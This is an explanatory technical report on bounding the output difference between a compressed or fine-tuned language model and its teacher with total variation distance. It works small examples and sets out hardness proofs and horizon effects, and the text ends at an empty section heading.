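# Certifying a compressed AI model against its teacher when the exact distance between them cannot be computed

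## What it means to compare a student model with its teacher

A large language model is expensive to run, and developers often release cheaper or more specialised versions alongside the original. Distillation trains a second, normally smaller model to imitate the original's outputs. Quantisation stores each of the original model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) in fewer bits, which rounds them slightly. Fine-tuning continues the original's training on new data, to add a skill or change the model's style. In distillation, the original model is usually called the teacher and the derived one the student, and this report uses the same terms for quantised and fine-tuned models.

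A student model should be compared with its teacher by output, over a whole answer or a whole task, because comparing weights is not much use. A distilled student may share neither weights nor architecture with its teacher. A quantised one has the same architecture and nearly the same weights, while fine-tuning deliberately changes the weights to fit new data. All these versions assign probabilities to text, and each method shifts those probabilities. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (Price, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes quantisation as an approximation error that developers accept in exchange for efficiency. It adds that even identical weights can give different output distributions when different software serves them.

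### Chains, hidden chains and language models

A Markov chain is a random process whose next step depends only on its present state. In the classic example, Markov counted how often vowels and consonants follow one another in *Eugene Onegin*, which gives a chain with two states and a probability for each move between them. A trajectory is a sequence of states, such as vowel, consonant, vowel. Its probability is the probability of the first state multiplied by the probabilities of the moves that follow. For a given number of steps n, called the horizon, the chain defines a probability distribution over trajectories. *Comparing Labeled Markov Chains* (Banse, Abate and Jungers, 2025) describes a second chain estimated from only part of the poem, with the same two states but slightly wrong probabilities. This second chain can be treated as a very small student model, with the first chain as its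 teacher.

In a hidden Markov chain, also called a labelled Markov chain, an observer sees a label at each step and never the state itself. Chen and Kiefer (2014), in *On the Total Variation Distance of Labelled Markov Chains*, call the labels observable and the states internal to the chain. Several states can carry the same label, so many different paths through the states may produce the same visible trajectory, and its probability is the sum over all of them. In the notation of Banse and colleagues, slightly simplified, the trajectory of labels $a_1,\dots,a_n$ has probability

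$$p(a_1,\dots,a_n)=\sum_{s_1\in[a_1]}\mu(s_1)\sum_{s_2\in[a_2]}P(s_1,s_2)\cdots\sum_{s_n\in[a_n]}P(s_{n-1},s_n)$$

where $\mu(s)$ is the probability of starting in state s, $P(s,s')$ the probability of moving from s to s′, and $[a]$ the set of states with label a. The formula looks worse than it is. A computer can go through the labels one at a time, keeping one running total per state, so the probability of any single trajectory is cheap.

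A language model produces text one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time, and the next token can depend on something thousands of tokens back. The process is still a Markov chain if the state is the whole prefix, that is, the prompt and everything the model has produced so far. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) proves that any model of this type is equivalent to a finite Markov chain. Each step appends a token to the state, and once the text fills the context window (the most text the model can take in at once), the oldest token drops out. The paper's toy model, with two tokens and a window of three, has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states. For GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, the paper puts the number of possible transitions at about $10^{9632}$. The equivalence is therefore useful for reasoning, but the full transition table is too large to write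 out.

At least nothing is hidden in this chain, since the visible tokens fix the state. For a given prompt, the probability of a trajectory is just the product of the next-token probabilities along it:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

A developer who can read those probabilities from the model needs n evaluations, one per prefix. When the model works as an agent, the trajectory also contains the observations returned after each action, such as the contents of a file it opened.

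### Total variation distance

In a simple example, the teacher emits the letter A with probability 0.5 at each step, and the student emits A with probability 0.6. Both emit B otherwise, and neither depends on the prefix. Real models are nothing like this, but a reader can calculate every quantity in the example by hand.

The total variation distance between two models is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. An event is any set of trajectories: all those that contain a password, say, or all those in which an agent deletes a file. The distance lies between 0, when the two distributions are identical, and 1, when some event is certain under one model and has probability zero under the other. Writing P for the teacher's distribution and Q for the student's,

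$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\max_{E}\,|P(E)-Q(E)|=\tfrac12\sum_{x}|P(x)-Q(x)|$$

where the sum runs over all trajectories x.

At one step, the gap on the event "A" is 0.1, and no other event has a larger gap. At two steps, the teacher gives each of AA, AB, BA and BB probability 0.25, while the student gives them 0.36, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.16. The largest gap at two steps is half the sum of the absolute differences, ½(0.11 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.09) = 0.11.

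No event has a larger gap in probability than the set of all trajectories that are more likely under the student than under the teacher. Both distributions sum to one, so the extra probability the student has on this set equals the probability it lacks elsewhere. The sum of absolute differences counts that amount twice, so half the sum equals the largest gap and the two formulas agree. At two steps, the set contains only AA, which has probability 0.36 under the student and 0.25 under the teacher. At three steps, the set is the event "at least two As", which has probability 0.648 under the student and 0.5 under the teacher.

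| Horizon | Event with the largest gap | Teacher | Student | Total variation distance | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.0204 |
| 2 | AA | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.0408 |
| 3 | at least two As | 0.5 | 0.648 | 0.148 | 0.0612 |

A third definition of total variation distance comes from running the two models side by side. A coupling is any way of drawing a teacher trajectory and a student trajectory from shared randomness so that each, taken alone, still has its own model's distribution. The total variation distance is the smallest probability, over all couplings, that the two trajectories differ. *Coupling* (Levin, 2010) gives the construction for a single step. Both models use the same random number, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The teacher emits A if the number is at most 0.5, and the student emits A if it is at most 0.6. Their outputs differ only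 when the number falls between 0.5 and 0.6, which happens with probability 0.1.

Repeating this coupling at every step is valid, but it makes the two trajectories differ more often than necessary. They differ somewhere with probability 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 at two steps and 0.271 at three. The best coupling lowers these probabilities to 0.11 and 0.148 by concentrating the disagreements in fewer runs. At two steps, when the trajectories differ at all, the student's is AA and the teacher's is nearly always BB. The average number of disagreeing letters at two steps is 0.2 under both couplings.

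The distance also limits how well anyone can tell the models apart. Suppose we choose one of the two models by flipping a fair coin, and a judge sees one trajectory from it and has to name the model. Price and colleagues recall the standard result that the best possible judge is wrong with probability (1 − TV)/2. At three steps in the example, that judge is right 57.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

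### KL divergence

People who compare language models in practice more often measure the KL divergence. It is the expected logarithm of the likelihood ratio, the probability of a trajectory under one model divided by its probability under the other, over trajectories that the first model produces:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

For one step of the example, using natural logarithms, this is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.0204. Swapping the student and teacher changes it to about 0.0201.

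Price and colleagues put its popularity down largely to the chain rule,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{x_{<t}\sim P}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\|\,Q(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)\big]$$

in which $x_{<t}$ is the prefix before step t. In words, the divergence over a whole trajectory is the sum of the per-step divergences, each averaged over the prefixes that the teacher produces. A developer can let the teacher write, compare the two next-token distributions at each prefix, and add up. In the example every step contributes the same 0.0204. Total variation distance has no such rule, and the sequence 0.1, 0.11, 0.148 gives a fair idea of how irregular it can be.

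KL divergence has no upper limit. If the teacher sometimes emits a token to which the student gives probability zero, the divergence is infinite, however rare the token. Price and colleagues illustrate this with a coin that lands heads with a tiny probability ε and another that never does. Their total variation distance is ε, but their KL divergence is infinite. This can happen in practice because many systems sample only from the most likely tokens at each step. If the teacher samples from the top 30 and the student from the top 20, the divergence is infinite. KL divergence is also not on the scale of a probability, so a developer has to convert a value such as 0.0612 before using it to judge how often the student will misbehave.

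### Carrying a test result over to the student

With total variation distance no conversion is necessary. Since no event can have a larger gap than the distance, every event E satisfies

$$Q(E)\le P(E)+\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

A certificate relies on the fact that the student's probability of doing something is at most the teacher's plus the distance between them. Chen and Kiefer had already considered using the distance this way in probabilistic model checking, the automated calculation of event probabilities in systems described as chains. If the distance between several chains is small and known, or has a known upper bound, calculating an event's probability in one chain may give good bounds for the others, which saves computing time. Similarly, if a benchmark marks each trajectory between 0 and 1, the student's average mark differs from the teacher's by at most the distance.

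At three steps in the example, the inequality is exact for "at least two As", where the student's probability equals the bound of 0.5 + 0.148 = 0.648. For BBB, the bound is 0.125 + 0.148 = 0.273, but the student's true probability is 0.064. The bound is loose here because the same distance has to cover every event, and it is nearly useless for failures much rarer than the distance itself. The teacher also still needs testing. If nobody has measured how often the teacher shows a behaviour, the distance limits how much the student's rate can differ from the teacher's, but it doesn't tell us the teacher's rate.

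Comparing a student with its teacher appeals to developers because the tests on the teacher already exist. Developers do apply one model's results to another, though on other grounds. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* (2026) is a model card, the document a developer publishes about a release, for a small model based on Gemini 3 Pro. To assess severe risks, Google relied on its evaluation of another related model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. That model had reached none of the capability thresholds in Google's safety framework, and Flash-Lite was less capable, so Google judged Flash-Lite unlikely to reach them either. In July, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026) made the same inference for the next small model because that model had no material gains over 3.1 Pro in the domains the framework covers.

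This argument is sensible for what a model can do, but it doesn't cover what a model tends to do, because a weaker model can refuse fair requests or reveal private data more often than a stronger one. Google measured some of these tendencies again and found that, from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to the 3.5 version built on it, the automated measure of unsafe text fell by 8.14 percentage points and unjustified refusals rose by 5.32. If the first figure is a share of responses, as it appears to be, then the total variation distance between the two models on that test's prompts is at least about 0.08, ignoring sampling error, because that distance can't be smaller than the difference in how often any one event occurs.

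Developers also have a regulatory incentive to compare a student with its teacher. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, signatories publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where this helps to reduce risks. Models that are "similarly safe or safer" are exempt, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, uses Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models as an example. If the developer can show that the largest is safe and applies similar mitigations to the smaller two, it has little more to do for them. A bound on the distance between student and teacher could be part of the evidence that the student is similarly safe.

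### Error and confidence

The exact distance is a sum over all trajectories. The Qwen models from Alibaba have a vocabulary of 151,643 tokens, so there are about 23 billion possible trajectories of just two tokens. Algebraic shortcuts don't make the sum tractable in general, because computing the distance is #P-hard (at least as hard as counting all solutions of any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly) even for very simple chains. In practice the distance is approximated, and it matters what kind of error the approximation allows.

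An additive error is a fixed amount. If the true distance is 0.148 and the method has additive error 0.01, the answer lies between 0.138 and 0.158. A relative error is a fraction of the true value, so a 10% relative error here means an answer between about 0.133 and 0.163. These ranges are similar, but they differ greatly when the distance is small. For a true distance of 0.001, the additive guarantee allows any answer from 0 to 0.011, which may be eleven times the true value, while the relative guarantee requires an answer between 0.0009 and 0.0011. If the distance is exactly zero, a method with a relative guarantee must return exactly zero, so it must also determine whether the two models are identical. This makes the relative guarantee much stronger. An additive guarantee is often enough for a certificate, because the distance is added to the other terms in the inequality, and using the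 top of the range, 0.158 instead of 0.148, loosens the bound by only 0.01.

Guarantees also differ in how certain they are. Chen and Kiefer prove that, for hidden Markov chains, the distance always lies between two numbers their algorithm computes, provided the arithmetic is correct. Price and colleagues instead estimate the distance from random trajectories and prove that the estimate falls within the stated error with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. At that level, up to one run in twenty may give a range that misses the true distance, and the output doesn't show which runs those are.

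A certificate is an upper bound on a difference or a failure rate, given with either a proof or a stated confidence level, and with the conditions under which it holds: the prompts, the horizon, the sampling settings and the software that served both models. When a certificate combines two statistical bounds, their chances of error can add up. Suppose tests on the teacher put its failure rate below 3% with 95% confidence, and a separate estimate puts the distance between teacher and student below 0.158 with 95% confidence. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the student's failure rate is below 18.8% with only 90% confidence.

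## Why the exact distance over long trajectories is intractable

The total variation distance at horizon n is half the sum of |P(x) − Q(x)| over all trajectories x. With two letters and a hundred steps there are 2¹⁰⁰ trajectories, and a computer that handled a billion of them a second would need about 40 trillion years. That rules out adding up the terms one by one, but it doesn't show that the distance is hard to compute, because many sums of this size can be computed without going through every term. For example, the probabilities P(x) of the same 2¹⁰⁰ trajectories add up to 1. The evidence that total variation distance has no such shortcut comes from comparing it with counting problems.

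### Counting solutions

The Boolean formula "(x₁ or x₂) and not x₃" has three variables, each true or false, and three of the eight possible assignments make it true. Checking one assignment is quick even for a long formula, but nobody knows a method that quickly counts the satisfying assignments of every formula.

Problems of this kind form the class #P (pronounced "sharp P"). The answer to a #P problem is the number of solutions to some puzzle, where a computer can check any proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. A problem is #P-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in #P, and #P-complete if it is also in #P itself. The better-known class NP contains the matching yes/no questions, such as whether a formula has any satisfying assignment. Banse and colleagues point out that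 counting the solutions also answers the yes/no question, so counting is at least as hard. It is probably much harder. Kiefer (2018), in *On Computing the Total Variation Distance of Hidden Markov Models*, cites Toda's theorem that a fast method for a #P-hard problem would also solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, a series of ever more complex classes built on NP. The hardness results below all rest on the standard conjecture that no fast method exists for #P-hard problems.

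A total variation distance can contain a count quite directly. Suppose a teacher writes n random bits and then one more random bit. The student does the same, except that whenever its first n bits satisfy a certain formula, its last bit is always 1. For each satisfying assignment, the teacher gives both endings probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, while the student gives them 0 and 2/2ⁿ⁺¹. Half the sum of these two differences is 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. All other trajectories have equal probability under both models, so

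$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\frac{\text{number of satisfying assignments}}{2^{n+1}}$$

For the formula above, the distance is 3/16, so anyone who knows it can recover the 3. *On Approximating Total Variation Distance* (Bhattacharyya, Meel and colleagues, 2023) uses this construction for Bayesian networks, which are distributions in which each variable depends directly on a few others. In the paper's version, the trajectory also records the intermediate steps of evaluating the formula, so no variable depends directly on more than two others.

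In this example, the KL divergence is also hard to compute, because the student does something complicated before it writes its last bit. The KL divergence of the student from its teacher, averaged over the student's trajectories, is the number of satisfying assignments times ln 2/2ⁿ, so computing it also gives the count. More surprisingly, the total variation distance is still #P-hard to compute for some models so simple that the KL divergence is easy to compute.

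### Large sums with a shortcut

The simplest such model emits each letter independently of the prefix, with probabilities that may vary from step to step. This is called a product distribution, and flips of differently biased coins are the standard example. The chain rule reduces the KL divergence between two product distributions to a sum of n one-step divergences, because the logarithm turns a product of probabilities into a sum.

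Squared differences have a shortcut too. Multiplying out the square gives

$$\sum_x\big(P(x)-Q(x)\big)^2=\sum_x P(x)^2-2\sum_x P(x)Q(x)+\sum_x Q(x)^2$$

and each sum on the right is a product of n small factors. In the earlier example with the letters A and B, the middle sum is (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4)ⁿ = 0.5ⁿ. The other two are 0.5ⁿ and 0.52ⁿ, so the whole expression comes to 0.52ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ. At three steps this is 0.0156, the same as the result of squaring and adding the eight differences by hand.

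For hidden chains, the middle sum is the probability that the two models, running independently, emit the same trajectory. Lyngsø, Pedersen and Nielsen (1999), in *Measures on Hidden Markov Models*, call it the co-emission probability and compute it for models of biological sequences. They fill in a table with one entry for each pair of states, one from each model. Each entry is the probability that the models have reached those two states while emitting identical labels. Each entry is computed from earlier ones, so the calculation does not depend on the number of trajectories. Three co-emission probabilities (the teacher with itself, the student with itself, and the teacher with the student) then give the sum of squared differences.

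Cortes, Mohri and Rastogi, in *On the Computation of Some Standard Distances between Probabilistic Automata*, extend this to every even power. They expand the power as one expands a square, and run several copies of the two models in parallel for each term. For squares, the running time grows at worst with the sixth power of the models' combined size, which is polynomial but still slow for large models. Their efficient algorithm for the KL divergence covers only unambiguous models, in which at most one path of states produces any given trajectory. In other models, the probability of a trajectory is a sum over paths, and the logarithm of that sum doesn't split into a separate term for each path.

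The squared distance can also test whether two hidden chains are identical, because a sum of squares is zero only if every difference is zero. Cortes and colleagues describe a faster test whose running time grows with the cube of the chains' combined size. Chen and Kiefer note that two chains on a shared set of states are identical if they agree on every trajectory whose length is twice the number of states. There are exponentially many such trajectories, but linear algebra reduces the comparison to a short list of equations, so a computer can check in polynomial time whether two hidden chains differ at all.

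It would be convenient to use the squared distance as a stand-in for total variation distance, but it becomes tiny when the difference is spread over many trajectories. The standard conversion (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality) multiplies it by the number of trajectories, takes the square root and halves the result. In the A/B example, this gives an upper bound on the total variation distance of

$$\tfrac12\sqrt{1.04^n-1}$$

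At three steps the bound is 0.177, fairly close to the true distance of 0.148. From 42 steps on, it is above 1 and therefore useless.

### What the absolute value does

A squared difference expands the same way whichever probability is larger, since (P − Q)² and (Q − P)² are equal. But to expand |P(x) − Q(x)|, we have to know which is larger, and that changes from one trajectory to the next.

For any single trajectory, it is easy to compute the student's and teacher's probabilities and see which is larger. It is hard to add up probabilities over all the trajectories where the student's is larger, unless that set has a simple description. In the A/B example it does, because which probability is larger depends only on how many As the trajectory contains. At a hundred steps there are 101 possible numbers of As, so the sum over 2¹⁰⁰ trajectories reduces to 101 terms, and the exact distance is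 easy to compute.

If the biases differ from step to step, the number of As no longer determines the sign. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is then a sum of different weights, one for each step, and the student's probability is larger when the total passes a threshold. This has the same structure as the counting version of the knapsack problem, which is to count the selections of items that stay under a weight limit and is #P-complete. Bhattacharyya and colleagues use this connection when they compare a product distribution with one that gives every trajectory the same probability.

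To prove that the distance is hard to compute, we have to show that a fast method for computing it could be used to solve a known #P-hard problem quickly. The resemblance to a knapsack problem isn't enough, because there might be a way to compute the distance without solving the knapsack problem.

### A proof with biased coins

*Total Variation Distance for Product Distributions is #P-Complete* (Bhattacharyya, Gayen and colleagues, 2024) gives such a proof in a few pages. It starts from the problem of counting how many subsets of a list of whole numbers multiply to a given target. For the numbers 2, 3 and 6 and the target 6, there are two such subsets, {6} and {2, 3}. For long lists the problem is #P-hard.

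The proof turns each number a into a coin that lands heads with probability a/(1 + a). In the example, the teacher flips three coins, which land heads with probabilities 2/3, 3/4 and 6/7. All three land tails with probability 1/3 × 1/4 × 1/7 = 1/84. Changing a coin from tails to heads multiplies the probability by that coin's number, so the probability of any outcome is 1/84 times the product of the numbers whose coins land heads. If only the coins for 2 and 3 land heads, for instance, the probability is 6/84. Counting the subsets that multiply to 6 is therefore the same as counting the outcomes with probability exactly v = 6/84.

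The distance now has to depend on these outcomes. The student flips three fair coins, so it gives every outcome probability 1/8. The comparison needs the student's probability to be v = 6/84 instead, so both models get a fourth coin, which always lands heads for the teacher and lands heads with probability 4/7 for the student. The student then gives each outcome that ends in heads probability 1/8 × 4/7 = 6/84. The gap between the models is largest on the set of outcomes that the teacher makes more likely than the student does. All of these end in heads, so the distance D is the total amount by which the teacher's probabilities exceed v, which is 48/84.

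The outcomes we want to count tie with v and contribute nothing to D. The proof therefore adds a fifth coin that breaks the ties, landing heads with probability 0.6 for the teacher and 0.4 for the student. Each tied outcome splits in two. In the version ending in heads, the teacher's probability is larger by 0.6v − 0.4v = 0.2v, and this counts towards the new distance D′. In the version ending in tails, the student's is larger, so it adds nothing. Where the teacher's probability was already above v, it stays larger in both versions, and the two excesses add up to the old one:

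$$\big(0.6\,P(x)-0.4\,v\big)+\big(0.4\,P(x)-0.6\,v\big)=P(x)-v$$

The table lists the contributions of all eight outcomes, in 84ths.

| Numbers whose coins land heads | Product | Contribution to D | Contribution to D′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 2 and 3 | 6 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 2 and 6 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 and 6 | 18 | 12 | 12 |
| 2, 3 and 6 | 36 | 30 | 30 |
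| Total | | 48 | 50.4 |

The two distances differ by 2.4/84, and each tie accounts for 1.2/84 of that, so there are two ties. If the fifth coin has probabilities ½ + β and ½ − β, the general formula is

$$\#\{x:P(x)=v\}=\frac{D'-D}{2\beta v}$$

Two exact distances and a division are therefore enough to solve the counting problem. (If v is at least 1/2ⁿ, the student's fourth coin would need a probability of heads above 1, or equal to it at the boundary. Bhattacharyya and colleagues then put the adjustment on the teacher's coin instead, and the rest goes through with small changes.)

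The tie-breaking works only if β is too small to change the sign for any other outcome. In the example, any β below 1/6 is safe, so 0.1 works. For n coins whose biases have m binary digits each, the proof uses β = 2^(−3nm). With a hundred coins and ten digits, this is 2⁻³⁰⁰⁰, so D and D′ agree to hundreds of decimal places and the count must be read from the digits after that.

The proof also places the problem in #P, apart from a scaling factor, because multiplying the distance by a suitable common denominator turns it into a whole number that can be computed as a #P counting problem. The student in the proof uses only three biases (½, the adjusted value on the fourth coin, and ½ − β), so the problem remains hard even under that restriction. This hardness applies only to exact computation, since *A simple polynomial-time approximation algorithm for the total variation distance (2022)* had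 already shown that the distance between product distributions is easy to approximate.

### Coin flips as a Markov chain

Banse and colleagues show that a chain with few states can represent such a product. For k coins they use 2k states, one for heads and one for tails at each position. The chain starts in the heads state of position 1 with probability p₁ and in the tails state otherwise. From either state it moves to the heads state of position 2 with probability p₂ and to the tails state otherwise, and so on to position k. Each state is labeled 1 or 0, so the trajectory of labels is the sequence of coin flips. A hundred coins need only 200 states, although there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible trajectories.

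Computing the exact distance between two such chains over k steps is therefore #P-hard. The difficulty doesn't come from hidden states, because an observer who counts the steps always knows which state the chain is in, even though several states share a label. In 2018 Kiefer left open whether approximating the distance is hard for chains of this kind, in which the state and the emitted label always determine the next state.

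The result also applies to language models, because a language model whose next-token probabilities depend only on the position, not on the earlier tokens, is a product distribution. A method that computed the exact distance for every pair of language models would therefore have to compute it for pairs of product distributions.

### A proof with hidden chains

Researchers had found hardness results for hidden chains much earlier. Lyngsø and Pedersen, in *Complexity of Comparing Hidden Markov Models* (2001), proved that computing the sum of absolute differences is NP-hard. They also showed that their technique could not prove the same for the KL divergence or for even powers. Cortes and colleagues (2007) extended the hardness result to all odd powers and conjectured that the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves every case. In 2014 Chen and Kiefer proved that it is NP-hard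 to decide whether the distance reaches a given threshold. They also found two chains with rational probabilities whose distance over unlimited trajectories is √2/4, an irrational number, which cannot be written out in full as a decimal. In 2018 Kiefer raised the lower bound from NP-hard to #P-hard and proved one version of the undecidability conjecture for chains without a fixed horizon.

His #P-hardness proof starts from finite automata. An automaton reads a word one letter at a time and moves between states. In a nondeterministic automaton, the same letter may allow several moves or none, and the automaton accepts a word if at least one path through the states ends in an accepting state. Counting the words of length n that such an automaton accepts is #P-complete. Counting the accepting paths is easy, using one running total per state, but it doesn't give the number of accepted words because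 one word can have many accepting paths.

A small automaton illustrates the construction. It reads the letters 0 and 1 and has two states, a start state s and an accepting state t. In state s, 0 leads back to s, and 1 leads to either s or t. In state t, 1 leads back to t, and 0 leads nowhere. Of the four words of length two, 00 and 10 have no accepting path, 01 has one, and 11 has two (s, s, t and s, t, t). The automaton therefore accepts two words of this length, through three accepting paths.

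Kiefer turns this into two chains that each emit a random word followed by an end mark of "blank", "plus" or "minus". The teacher picks both letters uniformly at random, then emits blank with probability ¼ and minus with probability ¾. The student also picks its letters uniformly at random, but as it emits them it takes a hidden random walk through the automaton. At each letter it takes each permitted move with probability ½, and with any remaining probability it enters a dead state that it never leaves. If the walk ends in the accepting state t, the student emits plus; otherwise it emits minus. Once the letters are fixed, each accepting path has probability ½ × ½ = ¼, so a word with two accepting paths ends in plus half the time.

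The table gives the probabilities of each word with each end mark, in sixteenths.

| Word | Accepting paths | Teacher (blank, minus, plus) | Student (blank, minus, plus) | Half the sum of differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 1, 3, 0 | 0, 4, 0 | 1 |
| 01 | 1 | 1, 3, 0 | 0, 3, 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 1, 3, 0 | 0, 4, 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 2 | 1, 3, 0 | 0, 2, 2 | 2 |
| Total | 3 | | | 5 |

The distance is 5/16. In the last column, each accepted word contributes its number of accepting paths, and each rejected word contributes 1. The total, 5, is therefore the number of accepting paths plus the number of rejected words. We can easily compute that there are 3 accepting paths, so we can deduce from the distance that the automaton rejects 5 − 3 = 2 words and accepts the other two.

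The absolute value causes that exception. On the mark "minus", the student's probability differs from the teacher's by (1 − k)/16, where k is the word's number of accepting paths. The difference is positive when k is 0, zero when k is 1, and negative when k is larger. Without the absolute value, the contributions would add up to a simple function of the total number of accepting paths, which is easy to compute but doesn't determine how many words have an accepting path.

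For an alphabet of k letters and an automaton with s states, Kiefer's general formula is

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=y+\frac{r}{(k\,s)^n}$$

where r is the number of rejected words of length n and y is a number that a computer finds in polynomial time (3/16 in the example). The two chains have only about n times as many states as the automaton, so the whole translation is quick.

A developer who wants a certificate may only need to know whether the distance is below, say, 0.1. Kiefer shows that this doesn't help in the worst case. For chains that always stop after a bounded number of steps, deciding whether the distance reaches a given threshold is complete for the class PP, whose typical problem is deciding whether more than half of all assignments satisfy a formula. A fast method for deciding this would also make it possible to count satisfying assignments quickly, using binary search over thresholds.

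### Which accuracy is hard to reach

Kiefer's formula also shows how accurate an approximation must be to solve the counting problem. Changing the number of rejected words by one changes the distance by 1/(ks)ⁿ. Since r is a whole number, an approximation within a third of that amount is enough to identify it. In the tiny example, the permitted error is 1/48, or about 0.02. With the same two letters and two states but a hundred steps, it is about 2 × 10⁻⁶¹.

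This is why Kiefer states the theorem for error bounds "in binary". Complexity theorists measure running time against the length of the input, which includes the error bound. A bound suitable for a number as small as 2 × 10⁻⁶¹ takes only about 200 binary digits to write down. Under the usual conjecture, the theorem rules out a method whose running time is polynomial in the number of digits, but not one whose running time grows with 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error. Such a method needs some multiple of 10,000 steps for an error of 0.01, which is feasible, and more than 10¹²⁰ steps for the error in the proof. Kiefer gives a sampling method of this type for chains of bounded length.

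Both papers by Bhattacharyya and colleagues summarise Kiefer's result as saying that additive approximation is #P-hard, without mentioning how small the error is, so a reader could conclude that even a rough estimate is intractable. The coin-flip proof also depends on extreme precision, since it has to resolve differences of size 2βv. A certificate that adds 0.01 to a failure rate needs far less precision.

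Even a rough estimate of the distance can be hard to compute if nobody can compute the probability of a given trajectory. Bhattacharyya and colleagues cite a 2003 result by Sahai and Vadhan about distributions that a circuit produces from random bits. Approximating the distance between two such distributions to within an additive error is as hard as the problems in a class called statistical zero knowledge, which researchers believe to be difficult. A developer who can see only a model's text, and not its token probabilities, is closer to this situation.

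These are all worst-case results, meaning that no fast method works for every pair of models. The pairs in the proofs are artificial, with probabilities chosen to produce exact ties or to simulate an automaton, and would not arise by accident in distillation. Some pairs are easy, like the one with the same bias at every step, and the theorems do not settle whether the distance between a particular language model and its quantised copy can be computed quickly.

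There is little reason to expect one, though. The polynomial-time methods for hidden chains take time that grows with the number of states, and a language model written as a Markov chain has too many states to go through even once. This rules out both the table of state pairs for squared differences and the equality test. In the example with the formula and the final bit, even deciding whether teacher and student differ is NP-hard, because they differ exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment.

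The difficulty of computing the distance also doesn't indicate its size. In that example, the distance is ½ if every assignment satisfies the formula and 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ if only one does. A student can be extremely close to its teacher even if no one can calculate the exact distance. The distance between the A/B pair is easy to calculate at any horizon, but it grows as the trajectories get longer.

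## Setting a horizon, and what goes wrong without one

In the example with the letters A and B, the distance is 0.1 at one step and 0.148 at three. At every horizon, the event whose probability differs most between the models is that As make up more than about 55% of the trajectory. This event separates the models better as trajectories get longer, because the share of As settles near 50% for the teacher and near 60% for the student.

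| Horizon | Event with the largest gap | Teacher | Student | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | at least 6 As | 0.377 | 0.633 | 0.256 |
| 100 | at least 56 As | 0.136 | 0.821 | 0.685 |
| 500 | at least 276 As | 0.011 | 0.987 | 0.976 |
| 1,000 | at least 551 As | 0.0007 | 0.9993 | 0.9986 |

The student's probability of emitting A is off by 0.1 at both the first step and the thousandth, so the student is no worse at the later step. But a certificate that adds 0.9986 to the teacher's failure rate is useless, because even a student that fails almost every time would satisfy it.

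### Trajectories without an end

If the two models never stop, the distance is exactly 1. In the long run, the share of As is above 55% with probability 1 under the student and with probability 0 under the teacher. Daca, Henzinger and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Distances between Markov Chains*, show that this happens however small the bias is. Their teacher emits two letters with equal probability, and their student emits one of the two with probability 0.5 + τ at every step. They count how often that letter appears in n steps and put a cut-off halfway between the two expected counts. By the central limit theorem, the gap between the models on this event is approximately

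$$\Phi(\tau\sqrt n)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{-\tau\sqrt n}{2\sqrt{0.25-\tau^2}}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The A/B pair has τ = 0.1, and at 1,000 steps the formula gives 0.9986, the same as the table. For small biases, the result depends almost entirely on τ√n. With τ = 0.001 the models need about ten million steps to get as far apart, but they do get there. Over unlimited trajectories the distance is 0 if τ is zero and 1 if it is anything else, so a nearly perfect student can score the same as a completely unrelated model.

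Exact equality between chains can be just as fragile. In *Perturbation equivalence in labelled Markov chains*, Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2026) study pairs of states that produce identical distributions over labels, and ask which pairs stay identical when the transition probabilities change but no new transitions appear. They prove that if a pair stays identical under all sufficiently small changes, it does so under changes of any size. Two states are therefore identical either because of the chain's structure or because of a numerical coincidence, and in the second case rounding the probabilities can make them differ.

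An infinite-horizon distance of 1 also doesn't show how long it takes to tell two models apart. Darwin and Kiefer (2022), in *On the Sequential Probability Ratio Test in Hidden Markov Models*, measure this with the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which moves up or down as each new label arrives. They prove that its average slope converges with probability 1. For models as simple as the A/B pair, the limiting slope is, up to sign, the KL divergence per step. A judge who keeps reading until the ratio passes a fixed threshold in either direction needs a number of labels inversely proportional to the slope. By the formula they use, identifying which model of the A/B pair is producing the labels, with at most a 1% chance of error, takes about 220 labels on average when it is the teacher.

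One of their examples compares two models of sleep, one for healthy people and one for diseased people, fitted to brain recordings cut into 30-second intervals. The models have distance 1, but the slope is only about 0.008 per interval, so telling them apart at the same 1% error would take nearly five hours of recorded sleep.

### What sampling cannot settle

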